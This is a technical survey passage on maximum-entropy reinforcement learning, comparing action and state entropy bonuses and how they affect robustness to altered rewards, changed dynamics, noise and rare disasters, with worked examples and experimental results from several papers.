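In the simplest example, an agent chooses once between two actions that lead to the same place. Each reward can be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible pairs of rewards form a square. Only the difference between the two rewards affects which action is better, so a line of possible differences covers every distinct ranking. An adversary that searches the square by trial and error can spend much of its time changing both rewards by the same amount, which has no effect on the ranking.

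Liu and colleagues' remedy is to choose one representative from each family of equivalent rewards and let the adversary search only among those, which leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged. The proof requires the shaping to preserve returns, not just policy rankings, so they set Φ to zero at the start. Without that condition the claim would fail, because lowering all of an agent's final rewards by 0.5 preserves the ranking of its policies but lowers their worst-case returns.

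The first test used a small grid world with an explicit adversary. Without the projection, a persistent share of the adversary's updates went in directions that made no difference. With the projection, that share was close to zero, and training settled at a substantially higher worst-case return.

The entropy bonus has no such adversary, because the formula already gives the worst reward. For this case, Liu and colleagues train a network to find the Φ that minimizes the reward under the log-sum-exp measure, subtract the shaping term, and then run PPO with the bonus. They tested this on eight tasks, including simulated robots, two Atari games and a robot hand that turns a pen. Compared with the same algorithm without the projection, the average return was 17.6% higher with an entropy bonus and 39.0% higher with a KL penalty. Gains on individual tasks ranged from 9% to 38% with entropy and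 from 12% to 108% with KL.

The 17.6% and 39.0% gains are large for a small change, but they must come from easier learning rather than a more robust objective. The projected reward gives every policy the same return as the original, so reward plus entropy is also the same, and perfect optimisation would give the same policy. Easier learning is useful in practice, but it doesn't change the theorem about altered rewards. Both gains were also measured under the original reward, not under altered ones.

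The benefit was smaller in the tests with altered rewards. During training, the experimenters randomly shifted the reward so that walking backwards was sometimes rewarded, then measured the policies' returns under the original reward. On the two-legged walker with the largest reported shift, the projection improved the average return only from −260 to −188. The two versions had returns of 2,862 and 3,386 without any shift, so both lost essentially all of their performance. To check that removing the shaping term was responsible for the improvement, Liu and colleagues added it back in steps of a quarter, and the return fell at every step.

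### A lower bound for changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine extend the argument to dynamics by treating a change in probabilities as a change in reward. Suppose a run has T steps and every reward is positive. Let p be the training dynamics, p̃ the changed dynamics, and R the total reward. The probability of each run under p̃ is its probability under p multiplied by the ratios p̃/p along the way. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

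log E_p̃[R] ≥ E_p[ log R ] + E_p[ Σ log( p̃(s′|s,a) / p(s′|s,a) ) ].

The last term resembles the earlier problem, with log p as the original reward and log p̃ as the altered one. The same inequality between entropy and log-sum-exp bounds it from below by the entropy of the policy plus the entropy of the dynamics, minus a budget ε. The result is

E_p̃[R] ≥ exp( J + log T − ε )

where J is the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1 on the training dynamics, but with a different reward:

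r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′|s, a).

Eysenbach and Levine call r̄ the pessimistic reward. The logarithm makes low rewards count for more. For example, rewards of 1 and 9 average 5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 3. The next-state entropy term favours states where the outcome is already random, which should be harder for an adversary to exploit. If the noise is the same everywhere, this term is a constant that the designer can ignore. Otherwise, computing it requires a model of the dynamics.

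The bound covers all changed dynamics p̃ within the budget ε. At each state the policy visits, the change from the original dynamics p is measured by the logarithm of the sum of p/p̃ over all actions and next states. The total of these logarithms over a run must be at most ε on average. A change uses much of the budget if it makes a formerly likely transition unlikely.

Eysenbach and Levine omit the −ε from the bound, but the bound fails without it. Their version also counts the entropy bonus on the left-hand side. For a single step with two equally likely actions and a reward that is always 1, it would guarantee a total of at least 2, but the actual total is 1.69.

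With the −ε included, the bound is valid but very loose. Suppose a run has deterministic dynamics and 10 steps, with four actions available and a reward of 1 at each step. The policy splits evenly between two of the actions. For the set to contain even the training dynamics, ε must be at least 10 log 4. The policy's entropy adds up to only 10 log 2, so the guaranteed return is 10/1,024, or about 0.01, while the policy actually earns 10. Each nat by which the entropy falls short of ε divides the guarantee by e. This shortfall grows with every step, and a robot's run can last a thousand steps.

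Eysenbach and Levine stress that maximum-entropy RL is not robust for the reward it trains on. To protect a reward r, the designer should train on r̄. Ordinary training on r gives a guarantee for a different reward, roughly exp(T r) when the noise is the same everywhere. Few designers would want this, because with T = 100, an action whose training reward is 0.1 higher than another's has about 22,000 times the other's reward under the guarantee.

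The bound also doesn't cover the barrier in the puck-pushing test. A solid barrier blocks some movements that were possible in training, so p̃ is zero where p is not, and the measured change is infinite. The high-temperature policy's varied routes, not the theorem, explain why it got round the barrier. Eysenbach and Levine present the result as a step towards explaining the observed robustness. A companion lemma links the size of the set to the policy's entropy, and they conclude from this that a larger temperature gives more protection. Their simulations are consistent with this, but the bound is too weak to explain the results.

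### Why the reward has to come in

Could a better proof turn this bound into an equality like the one for altered rewards? Ashlag and colleagues prove that it can't. Their theorem covers any term Ω that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics, such as an action or state entropy bonus. Unless Ω is always zero, no uncertainty set of dynamics makes

worst expected reward over the set = expected reward + Ω

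true for every reward function.

Suppose the reward is c everywhere. Changing the dynamics then has no effect on the agent's reward, so the worst-case and expected rewards are both c, and Ω is zero. Since Ω doesn't depend on the reward, it is zero for every other reward too.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step wherever the puck is on the table. Barriers can't reduce its reward, yet an entropy bonus still favours varied pushes. If the table instead has a single goal, a barrier can take away all of the agent's reward, but the bonus for a given policy is the same as before. The bonus therefore doesn't measure how much reward a change in the dynamics would remove, because that depends on the reward function.

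The theorem only rules out an exact match that holds for all rewards. It doesn't rule out lower bounds, such as the one above, or terms that depend on the reward. The bonus can still help in particular tasks, and often does.

### Penalties that depend on the value function

The natural way to include reward in the penalty is through the value of a state, which is the return the agent expects from there onward. Suppose a push sends the puck to a good spot worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a dead end worth 0 with probability 0.1, for an average of 9. If the adversary can shift 0.1 of probability from the good spot to the dead end, the average falls to 8. If both spots are worth 10, the average stays at 10 after the same shift. The right penalty therefore depends on how much the values of the possible next states differ.

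Derman and colleagues call their version a twice regularised Markov decision process, because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. They show that the robust value of a policy equals its value under this penalty. A simple case shows the form it takes. At each state s, let the adversary change the list of rewards by a vector of length at most a, and the table of next-state probabilities by at most b, with lengths measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. If b is small enough that all probabilities stay between 0 and 1, the worst changes reduce the agent's value by

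‖π(·|s)‖ × ( a + γ b ‖v − v̄‖ )

at each step, where v lists the values of all states and v̄ is their average. The length of π(·|s) is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action, and 0.5 for an even split between four actions. The penalty thus still favours varied actions, but the part for changed dynamics grows with the differences in value. With a constant reward those differences vanish and so does that part, as the constant-reward argument requires.

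*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the extended version, presents the equivalence as a way to build learning methods that have robustness guarantees and need less computation. The agent needs only a correction to its value updates, not an adversary. But the correction depends on the values it is correcting and on the length of a vector with one entry per state. This length is hard to compute for a robot with a continuous range of positions.

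Another option is to keep the entropy bonus and add protection against changed dynamics separately. Mai and Jaillet, in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021), do this because they regard policies trained with the bonus as sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. They put the adversary inside the soft value update:

V(s) ← α log Σ exp( ( r(s, a) + γ min_q E_q[ V(s′) ] ) / α )

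Here q ranges over the possible next-state distributions for that state and action. The log-sum-exp over actions has the same role as before, and the minimum over q accounts for uncertainty in the dynamics. Repeating the update provably converges to a unique solution when the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. If the set of possible distributions is a KL ball, meaning all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the estimated one, the extra computation grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

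Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, apply a similar minimum to larger problems. For a KL ball of size ε around the training dynamics p, the worst average value of the next state is

max over η ≥ 0 of: −(1/η) log E_p[ exp( −η V(s′) ) ] − ε/η

This replaces a search over all distributions with a search over the single number η. The worst distribution is found by multiplying the probability of each next state by exp(−η V(s′)) and rescaling, which shifts probability toward bad outcomes. In the example with the dead end, a budget of 0.044 nats gives η = 0.081. The good spot's weight shrinks by a factor of 2.25 relative to the dead end's, the probability of the dead end doubles to 20%, and the average value falls from 9 to 8. The formula is again a log-sum-exp, but with the sign reversed and over outcomes that the agent can't choose.

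Solving for η at every step would take too long, so a neural network learns to predict it. Kim and Sreenath apply the same weighting to an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters. Simulators in which the current policy does badly get more weight, again within a KL budget, whereas domain randomisation samples easy and hard simulators equally often.

A simulated two-legged walker was trained with its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength between 80% and 120% of normal, then tested with one parameter at a time varied from 50% to 150%. Inside the training range, the method did about as well as ordinary PPO. Outside it, PPO's performance collapsed, while the method's declined only modestly and stayed better than that of three other robust methods. Removing either the predicted η or the weighting of simulators reduced robustness, and removing both reduced it most.

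In a harder task, a quadrotor had to move a weight on a cable along a set path. In training, the weight was up to 0.25 kg and the cable up to 0.5 m long. In the test, both were twice the training maximum, and the random forces on the quadrotor were up to twice as strong.

| Method | Error in training conditions (cm) | Error in test conditions (cm) | Crashes in test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
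| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst simulations | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| RARL, which trains an adversary alongside the agent | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The errors only count flights that didn't crash, which makes methods that crashed often look better than they should. The crash rates are less certain because Kim and Sreenath report 20 flights per method, and a method that crashes 12% of the time would get through a set of 20 flights without a crash about one time in 13. (A rate of exactly 12% is also impossible with 20 flights, so some of the numbers must be approximate.) The comparison with PPO, which crashed 40% of the time, is much more reliable.

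The formula probably doesn't guarantee the result with the heavier weight. A KL ball contains only distributions that reweight outcomes possible under the training dynamics. Doubling the weight and the length of the cable probably produces movements that none of the training simulators would, and distributions that include those movements lie outside the ball whatever its size. The method seems to have learned a cautious way of flying that carried over to the heavier weight, much as the high-temperature policies carried over to barriers that their theorem doesn't cover. Kim and Sreenath didn't compare the method with a maximum-entropy algorithm at a high temperature, so their experiments don't show how much the exponential weighting adds beyond the effect of a large action bonus.

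## Tasks with few safe actions: where the bonus helps and where it harms

The theorems about worst cases don't say how the action entropy bonus will affect a particular task. The soft value is a more practical guide. For a continuous range of actions, an integral takes the place of the sum in its formula:

V(s) = α log ∫ exp( Q(s, a) / α ) da.

Suppose that actions covering a width w are all worth Q, and that the rest are so bad that their exponentials are close to zero. The formula then reduces to

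V(s) = Q + α log w.

When the number of actions is finite, w is the number of good ones. Halving w lowers the value of the state by 0.69α, so the agent will give up some task reward to reach states with more good actions.

The formula counts actions that are about equally good, even if none of them is good. It therefore gives a high count both to a state where every action is safe and to a state where every action leads to the same crash. This is why one 2025 study could find that the bonus kept agents away from danger, while another found that it led them into failure.

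### Keeping away from a cliff

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show a case where the bonus helps in *Viability of Future Actions*, beginning with a small grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the right-hand column. Three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move until it arrives. It can normally move in four directions, but a fence removes any move onto the cliff, which leaves three moves on the squares next to the cliff.

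With four moves available, the policy's entropy can reach 1.39 nats, but beside the cliff it can't exceed 1.10. At a temperature of 4, this difference changes the entropy bonus by 1.15, slightly more than the penalty for a move, so a short detour can increase the total of reward and bonus. The cliff also affects squares two moves away. All four directions are open there, but one leads to a square with less entropy, so the agent chooses it less often and its entropy is slightly below the maximum.

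As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely path moves further from the cliff and takes longer. If the agent maximises entropy alone, with no cost for moving, it can abandon the target. Starting from the left, it heads for the top left corner, because the way to the target passes squares with fewer options. (Reaching the target doesn't end the run, and the agent keeps collecting the full bonus there. It therefore has no reason to put off finishing, unlike the agents that Yu and colleagues studied.)

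Massiani and colleagues use the total discounted entropy of a policy as a measure of its robustness, and prove that it never falls as the temperature rises. Let policy A be the best at temperature α and policy B the best at a higher temperature β, with expected task returns G and total entropies S. Since each is the best at its own temperature,

G_A + α S_A ≥ G_B + α S_B

G_B + β S_B ≥ G_A + β S_A.

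Adding the two lines and cancelling the returns leaves (β − α)(S_B − S_A) ≥ 0, so B has at least as much entropy as A. The further claim that policies with more entropy cope better with disturbances rests on experiments, not on this proof.

### From a fence to a penalty

Designers seldom know in advance which actions are safe, so they can't forbid the unsafe ones. They can instead subtract a penalty p from the reward when the agent enters a failure state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a large enough finite penalty gives the same best policies as forbidding unsafe actions. With the entropy bonus it doesn't, because the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), which is never zero, so the agent always has some chance of taking an unsafe action.

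Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty can still bring the agent's behavior as close to that of the fenced problem as the designer likes. For any small positive numbers δ and ε, there is a finite penalty above which every unsafe action has a probability of at most δ, and every safe action has a probability within ε of its probability in the fenced problem. Once these differences are small enough, the most likely action in each state is the same as with the fence, barring ties. Engineers often switch off the randomness after training, and an agent that always takes its most likely action is then safe from every state where safety is still possible.

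The penalty has to grow with the temperature, α. For an unsafe action to be a million times less likely than a safe one, its Q-value must be lower by 13.8α, which is 13.8 when α is 1 and 138 when α is 10. In the grid, a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty. Delay makes the problem worse because later penalties are discounted. With a discount of 0.95, the penalty for a crash 50 steps after the fatal mistake has 8% of its full value at the time of the mistake. Applying the penalty earlier, for example when a car starts to skid, reduces the size of the penalty needed.

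### Stronger noise than in training

Massiani and colleagues then trained soft actor-critic at ten fixed temperatures on two simulated tasks. In the first, a motor had to keep a pendulum from falling more than 90° from upright. The reward favoured leaning at 40°, which the motor was too weak to hold, so the agent was rewarded for approaching states from which it could not recover. The second task was Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a large penalty for falling.

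The experimenters did 25 training runs at each temperature, without external noise. In the tests, each policy took its most likely action, and the experimenters added random noise to that action at every step. A noise level of 1.0 means a random amount between −1.0 and 1.0. Commands ranged from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for Hopper. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure.

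| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

The pendulum results are strong evidence that the bonus can protect against noisy actions. At higher temperatures the agent held the pendulum closer to upright, which earned less reward but left more room for error. The protection came from where the agent had learned to keep the pendulum. It didn't come from having several routes available, as it did in the puck-pushing experiment, because the agent took only its most likely action in the tests.

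The Hopper results are harder to interpret because they varied a lot between training runs, and success only meant not falling. At high temperatures, some robots learned to hop slowly, while others stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. Standing still is very robust, but nobody would want to deploy a robot that does only that, and some of the improvement in the last column probably comes from robots that stood still.

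The protection is a property of the best policy at a given temperature, not just of the training that finds it. When robustness matters, Massiani and colleagues therefore advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature towards the end of training.

### A good state with few options

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) constructs a small problem in which the same preference for options makes the agent choose badly. At the start, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad state. In the good state it picks again, and earns 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1 but loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it does.

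An agent that maximises reward should obviously go to the good state and pick a number near zero. With α = 1, the soft values are

V(good) = log( 0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰ ) = −0.609

V(bad) = log( 2 e⁻¹ ) = −0.307.

Multiplying by the discount of 0.99 gives Q-values at the start of −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad state, so the agent prefers the bad state. The good state's reward is higher by 2, but the bad state's range of equally valuable actions is ten times as wide, which makes its entropy bonus larger by log 10, or about 2.30. The extra actions are worthless to a designer because they all lose 1.

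The exact maximum-entropy policy would go to the bad state 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse, settling in the middle of the wrong half of the range. Its Gaussian policy has to be very narrow in the good state to avoid the loss of 20, so it collects even less entropy there than the formula assumes. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran with no entropy term, learned to go to the good state.

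More training wouldn't correct the error. The two soft values are exact, so an agent with unlimited data and a perfect critic would have the same preference. Zhang and colleagues also trained a second critic, without entropy, on the experience soft actor-critic collected. It ranked the good state higher, so the data were sufficient to learn the correct ranking.

In this problem the preference reverses when the temperature α falls below 2/log 10, or about 0.87. But lowering the temperature only reduces the harm without eliminating it. At α = 0.2, the agent would still prefer a bad state with a reward of 0.6 to a good state with a reward of 1.

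A larger penalty can also reverse the preference, in line with the cliff results. If the penalty for the bad state were 1.4 instead of 1, the good state would have a slightly higher soft value. The penalty would have to be about 6 for the agent to go to the good state 99% of the time. Another remedy is to keep entropy in the policy loss but remove it from the Q-values. With α still at 1, the Q-values at the start become 0.99 and −0.99, and the agent goes to the good state 88% of the time.

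### Building the trap into any task

Zhang and colleagues generalise the toy problem with a construction they call the entropic bifurcation extension. They take any task with continuous actions, choose a state s, and insert a new state between s and each state s′ that can follow it. In the new state, actions in one range of width w₁ lead on to s′, and actions in another range of width w₂ end the run with a fixed reward. If the first kind of action is worth Q₁ and the second Q₂, the soft value of the new state is

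V = α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) ).

By choosing the widths and the final reward, they can give V any value they like. They can therefore set the values of everything that follows s so that the maximum-entropy policy at s becomes any distribution π they choose. The Q-values needed for this are

Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s).

The soft value of s itself stays as it was, so the change doesn't affect the policy in the rest of the task.

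An ordinary reward-maximising agent avoids the trap by taking an action that leads to s′ in each new state, provided that ending the run yields a lower return. A small extra reward makes up for the one-step delay, so the best achievable return is unchanged. But if Zhang and colleagues insert such states throughout the task, the maximum-entropy policy can end up with the return of the worst policy in the original task.

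The construction can't distinguish between actions with identical results, so it requires different actions to lead to different places, which is a mild requirement for a robot. A more important limitation is that the theorem only proves that such tasks exist. Experiments would have to show whether real control problems resemble them.

### Cars, quadrotors and a four-legged robot

Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Three of the tasks required precise control: steering a car along a curve at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a path by setting the speed of each rotor, and making a four-legged robot with eight joints walk. PPO's learning curves ended higher than soft actor-critic's on all three.

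Soft actor-critic learned quickly on a simplified quadrotor, where it controlled only the total thrust and the forward tilt. When it had to control all four rotors, it always failed, while PPO succeeded. Option-counting predicts a change in this direction. If a tenth of each control's range is acceptable, then 1 in 100 actions is acceptable with two controls, and 1 in 10,000 with four.

PPO differs from soft actor-critic in many other ways, so its success doesn't prove that entropy was the problem. To test this more directly, Zhang and colleagues trained critics with and without entropy on the same data and compared them at moments when the car or quadrotor was about to leave its path. For the car, the critic without entropy gave high values only to a small region of actions, which included PPO's choice to brake and steer back. The critic with entropy favoured a broad region of actions, many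 of them about equally poor, that took the car further off course.

They then built a version of soft actor-critic, SAC-AdaEnt, that trains both critics throughout. For each state, it samples several actions and measures how similar the two critics' values for those actions are. If the similarity is below a threshold, the policy learns from the critic without entropy in that state. The policy loss keeps its entropy term, so the algorithm in effect switches, state by state, between the two versions of the bonus that Yu and colleagues compared. The table shows average returns, where higher is better.

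| Algorithm | Car | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

The improvement on the quadrotor is convincing, and the standard deviation also fell from 245 to 45. The evidence is weaker for the car, where the difference of 753 is about the same size as the standard deviations, 868 and 725. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm, and the same change improved its average return on all three tasks.

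Automatic temperature tuning helped on the car but hurt on the quadrotor, and it never outperformed PPO on the precise tasks. It sets one temperature for all states, but these tasks need precise actions in some states and can tolerate varied actions in others. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that every change in α also shifts the critic's learning target, because the Q-values include entropy weighted by α.

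Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAC-AdaEnt is more a diagnostic tool than a finished algorithm, because comparing the critics properly is unrealistic when there are many controls. Its similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between the two lists, is also crude. The lists (100, 101) and (101, 100) rank two actions in opposite orders, yet their similarity is 0.99995.

On the other three tasks, soft actor-critic beat PPO. In one, a wall stood between the agent and its goal. PPO moved towards the goal, narrowed its choice of actions too early and got stuck in front of the wall, while soft actor-critic found the way round. On Hopper, entropy led the robot to lean forward, which earned less at that stage of training but eventually led to faster hopping. In these tasks entropy improved exploration rather than robustness, but it did so through the same distortion of the Q-values that ruined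 the quadrotor's flight.

### Rare disasters

Q-values are averages, so the bonus treats two actions with the same average return as equally acceptable, even if one occasionally ends in disaster. Ashlag and colleagues prove that this can lower conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fixed share of runs, by any amount. For any temperature, any share and any number M, there is a task where the best policy with an entropy bonus has a CVaR lower by M than that of the best policy without one. The theorem covers both the action and the state entropy bonus.

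Their proof uses a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble with a slightly lower average. Suppose the safe action always gives 10, while the gamble gives 20 with probability 0.99 and −990 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. An ordinary agent always takes the safe action. With an action bonus and α = 1, the agent gambles 47.5% of the time, because a difference of 0.1 in Q-value hardly affects its action probabilities. Its average return falls only from 10 to 9.95, but its average over the worst tenth of runs falls from 10 to −37.5.

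Making the loss ten times larger, and raising the usual prize to 110 to keep the average at 9.9, lowers the figure to about −461. Still larger losses, offset in the same way, can lower it without limit. A designer who looked only at average returns would not notice the difference. Like the bifurcation theorem, this example proves only that bad cases exist, but the case is an ordinary one, with a rare, severe failure and a good result the rest of the time.

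### Checking a task beforehand

A designer can roughly estimate whether a task is likely to have the same trap as the toy problem. If only a fraction f of the action range is acceptable in a critical state, the agent gives up as much as α log(1/f) of entropy bonus compared with a state where all actions are equally good. For a quadrotor with four rotors, each of which must stay within a tenth of its range, f is 1/10,000. At α = 0.2, the loss is 1.84 per step, or about 73 over 50 steps with a discount of 0.99. If flying precisely adds less task reward than that, compared with drifting off course, the agent may learn to drift. With automatic tuning, α isn't known in advance, so the designer would have to take it from a short trial run.

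Listing the states where the agent has the most freedom also makes it easier to predict whether the bonus will help or harm. In the cliff grid, these are the squares far from danger, and a higher temperature makes the agent safer. In the toy problem, the agent has the most freedom in a state where it has already failed. The car and quadrotor rewards had no separate penalty for failure, only penalties that grew with distance from the path or with tilt, so adding a failure penalty might have helped. Ending the run at failure also acts as an extra penalty, but only if the entropy bonus is positive.

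A short trial with a second critic, trained without entropy, can test these estimates. If the two critics rank actions differently just before the car leaves the road, the temperature is probably too high for that part of the task, or the penalty too low. The results should also include the worst tenth of runs separately from the average, and someone should watch the agent, since a success rate alone would not have shown that some of the hoppers were standing still.

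## A bonus for visiting varied states

The state entropy bonus rewards an agent for spreading its visits over many states, which usually means using several routes. With only an action entropy bonus, a robot arm can pick every small movement at random and still push the puck along roughly the same line each time, because the deviations partly cancel. If a wall then blocks that line, the random movements are of little help.

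### One corridor or two

Suppose two corridors, each ten squares long, lead to the goal, and the right-hand one earns 1 less in total task reward. Let the temperature α be 0.2. With an action bonus, randomizing between the corridors adds entropy only at the fork, and the best policy goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/α)), or 0.7%. With a state bonus, randomizing spreads the agent's visits over both corridors for all ten steps that follow, so the entropy counts ten times as much. The best policy then goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/(10α))), or 38%. If a wall closes the left-hand corridor and the agent can't turn back, the policy with the action bonus fails in more than 99% of runs, and the one with the state bonus in 62%.

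The contrast is smaller in open space, where small deviations can add up to a different route, as they probably did in Eysenbach and Levine's puck-pushing test.

### From entropy to a reward for each step

The objective that Ashlag and colleagues study is

E[ r(s, a) ] + α H(d)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later visits counting for less. Since H(d) is the average of −log d(s) over the agent's visits, each visit to s in effect earns a bonus of −α log d(s). In a state that takes up 10% of the agent's time, the bonus is 2.3α, and in one that takes up 1% it is 4.6α.

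The bonus changes whenever the policy does, unlike an ordinary reward. If the agent spends all its time in one room, the bonus for the next room is high. Once the agent has moved there, the first room has the higher bonus, and an algorithm that doesn't account for this change can send the agent back and forth indefinitely. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) associates such oscillations with bottlenecks and hard-to-reach regions.

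The agent also can't observe d(s). In a small grid it can count visits, but a robot never returns to exactly the same position, so every count would be 1. The usual solution is to measure how far each visited state is from its neighbours. Take N visited states, and let R be the distance from one of them to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius R around that state contains about k of the N points, so

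density × volume of the ball ≈ k/N.

In D dimensions the volume is proportional to R^D, which gives

−log density ≈ D log R + a constant.

A large distance R between a state and its neighbours therefore means the agent rarely visits that region, and the average of log R measures the entropy up to a constant and a factor of D, the number of dimensions. For the position of a puck on a table, where D is 2, a tenfold increase in R means a hundredfold decrease in density.

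Ashlag and colleagues add α log(1 + R) to the reward at each step. The 1 prevents the bonus from falling to minus infinity when the neighbours are at exactly the same point, as often happens in a grid. But it also makes the bonus nearly proportional to the distance R when R is far below 1, whereas estimating entropy requires the logarithm of R. For example, if an algorithm measures the puck's position in metres, neighbours 1 cm and 10 cm away give bonuses of 0.010α and 0.095α. Agents trained this way still earn more for visiting states they have seldom visited, but they only approximately maximise the entropy in the theorems.

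A designer also has to decide which parts of the state count toward the bonus. In the puck-pushing task, Ashlag and colleagues measured distances only between puck positions. If they had included the arm's joints, the agent could have earned the bonus by varying the arm's movements without changing the puck's path.

### An adversary who sees the whole route

The state bonus, like the action bonus, gives exactly the worst case over a set of altered rewards. Let r(s) be the average reward that the policy earns in state s, and let the cut to s be the amount by which the adversary lowers it. With S states, the adversary may choose any cuts that satisfy

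α log Σ exp( cut(s) / α ) ≤ α log S + ε.

By the same duality argument as for the action bonus, the worst expected reward is

E[r] + α H(d) − α log S − ε

and the adversary reaches it with

cut(s) = α log( S d(s) ) + ε.

(The formula that Ashlag and colleagues print for the worst reward lacks the log S term. Without it, the adversary would leave part of its allowance unused.)

The adversary therefore lowers the reward most in the states the agent visits most. For the action bonus, the corresponding formula is α log( A π(a|s) ) + ε, where A is the number of actions. This adversary's reductions depend only on how predictable the agent's actions are in each state, not on how often the agent visits it.

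In the corridors, suppose that the agent can either walk or hop to the next square, with the same result. With α = 1 and ε = 0, and ignoring the fork, the adversaries can reduce the agent's reward per step by these amounts:

| Behaviour | Action-bonus adversary | State-bonus adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left, walks or hops at random | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes left or right at random, always walks | 0.69 | 0 |

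An agent that always goes left is fully protected against the action-bonus adversary as long as it varies its gait. The state-bonus adversary can still lower the reward throughout the left-hand corridor and raise it in the right-hand one, which the agent never enters. This change more closely resembles a problem that affects a whole region.

The temperature α determines how much the adversary can concentrate its cuts. It can cut a single state's reward by up to ε + α log S if it raises rewards elsewhere. With two states and ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.57 at α = 0.1, 1.19 at α = 1 and 7.43 at α = 10. As with the action bonus, the condition approaches a cap of ε on the largest cut as α falls to zero, and a cap of ε on the average cut as α grows. Ashlag and colleagues prove that raising α never removes a reward function from the set.

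Moving the goal to another square is an example of a large but offsetting change. On a grid of 64 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal, the old square loses 1 and the new one gains 1, so the largest cut is 1 but the average cut is zero. The budget ε needed to include this change is almost 1 when the temperature α is very low, 0.58 at α = 0.1 and 0.017 at α = 1.

But a high temperature doesn't ensure a useful guarantee. The worst case also includes the term α(log S − H(d)), which is 1.45 at α = 1 for an agent that divides its time equally among the 15 squares of one direct path. This agent's average reward is 1/15 per step, so its guarantee is far below zero. Only an agent that covers the grid almost evenly gets a useful guarantee, and few designers would want an agent to do that.

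For changed dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound similar to Eysenbach and Levine's for the action bonus. They measure the change by how much it alters the agent's visits. If d̃(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s under the changed dynamics, the bound covers every change with

α log( (1/S) Σ ( d(s) / d̃(s) )^(1/α) ) ≤ ε.

Adding an action bonus at the same temperature doesn't change this set, but it weakens the bound unless the policy already chooses its actions uniformly. Ashlag and colleagues don't conclude that the action bonus is harmful, because they don't claim that either bound is tight and their experiments show that the bonus often helps.

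Like the bound for the action bonus, the bound for the state bonus doesn't cover a wall across the agent's usual route, because the measured change is infinite. It also uses the average logarithm of the reward, which is minus infinity in a task that gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal. The evidence that the state bonus helps against walls therefore comes from experiments.

### Walls, scattered obstacles and moved goals

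Ashlag and colleagues ran their first tests in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. They trained agents on an empty 8-by-8 grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and received a reward of 1 only for reaching the bottom right corner. It could step forward, turn left or turn right. One group of agents had no bonus, another had an action bonus, and a third had a state bonus plus some action bonus. For each kind of bonus, the researchers chose the largest weight that lowered performance on the original task by less than 5%. They trained 25 agents of each kind from different random seeds, tested each for 200 episodes, and compared success rates at many time limits, because a single limit might have favoured one method.

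The largest disturbance was a vertical wall six squares long in a random column, which left only two of the eight rows open. The agents with the state bonus reached the goal significantly more often than both other groups, as we would expect from the corridor example.

When the researchers instead scattered seven single-square obstacles at random, the agents without a bonus did poorly and both bonuses helped. The action bonus alone worked slightly better. An agent can usually sidestep a single blocked square by acting randomly, so it has less need for a different route.

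In the last grid test, the goal moved from the corner where the agent had always found it to a random square. The action bonus helped, presumably because the agent sometimes strayed onto squares near its usual path. The state bonus helped more, especially when the new goal was far from the old one.

Ashlag and colleagues then trained agents on Pusher, a simulated task of pushing a puck to a goal, and put three blocks, each 3 cm wide, across the direct route. A run succeeded if the puck ended less than 0.1 from the goal. Agents trained with the state bonus were again substantially more robust than those trained with the action bonus or no bonus. As the researchers raised the state bonus's temperature, success with the blocks in place increased and then levelled off.

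Eysenbach and Levine's policy with only an action bonus often got around a very similar barrier, but they compared it with a policy that had almost no bonus. Ashlag and colleagues compared the action bonus with the state bonus while limiting how much each could reduce performance on the original task. A higher action temperature might have done better against the blocks, but with a greater loss on the original task. Comparing the bonuses at a similar loss is more useful to a designer who has to give up some ordinary performance for robustness.

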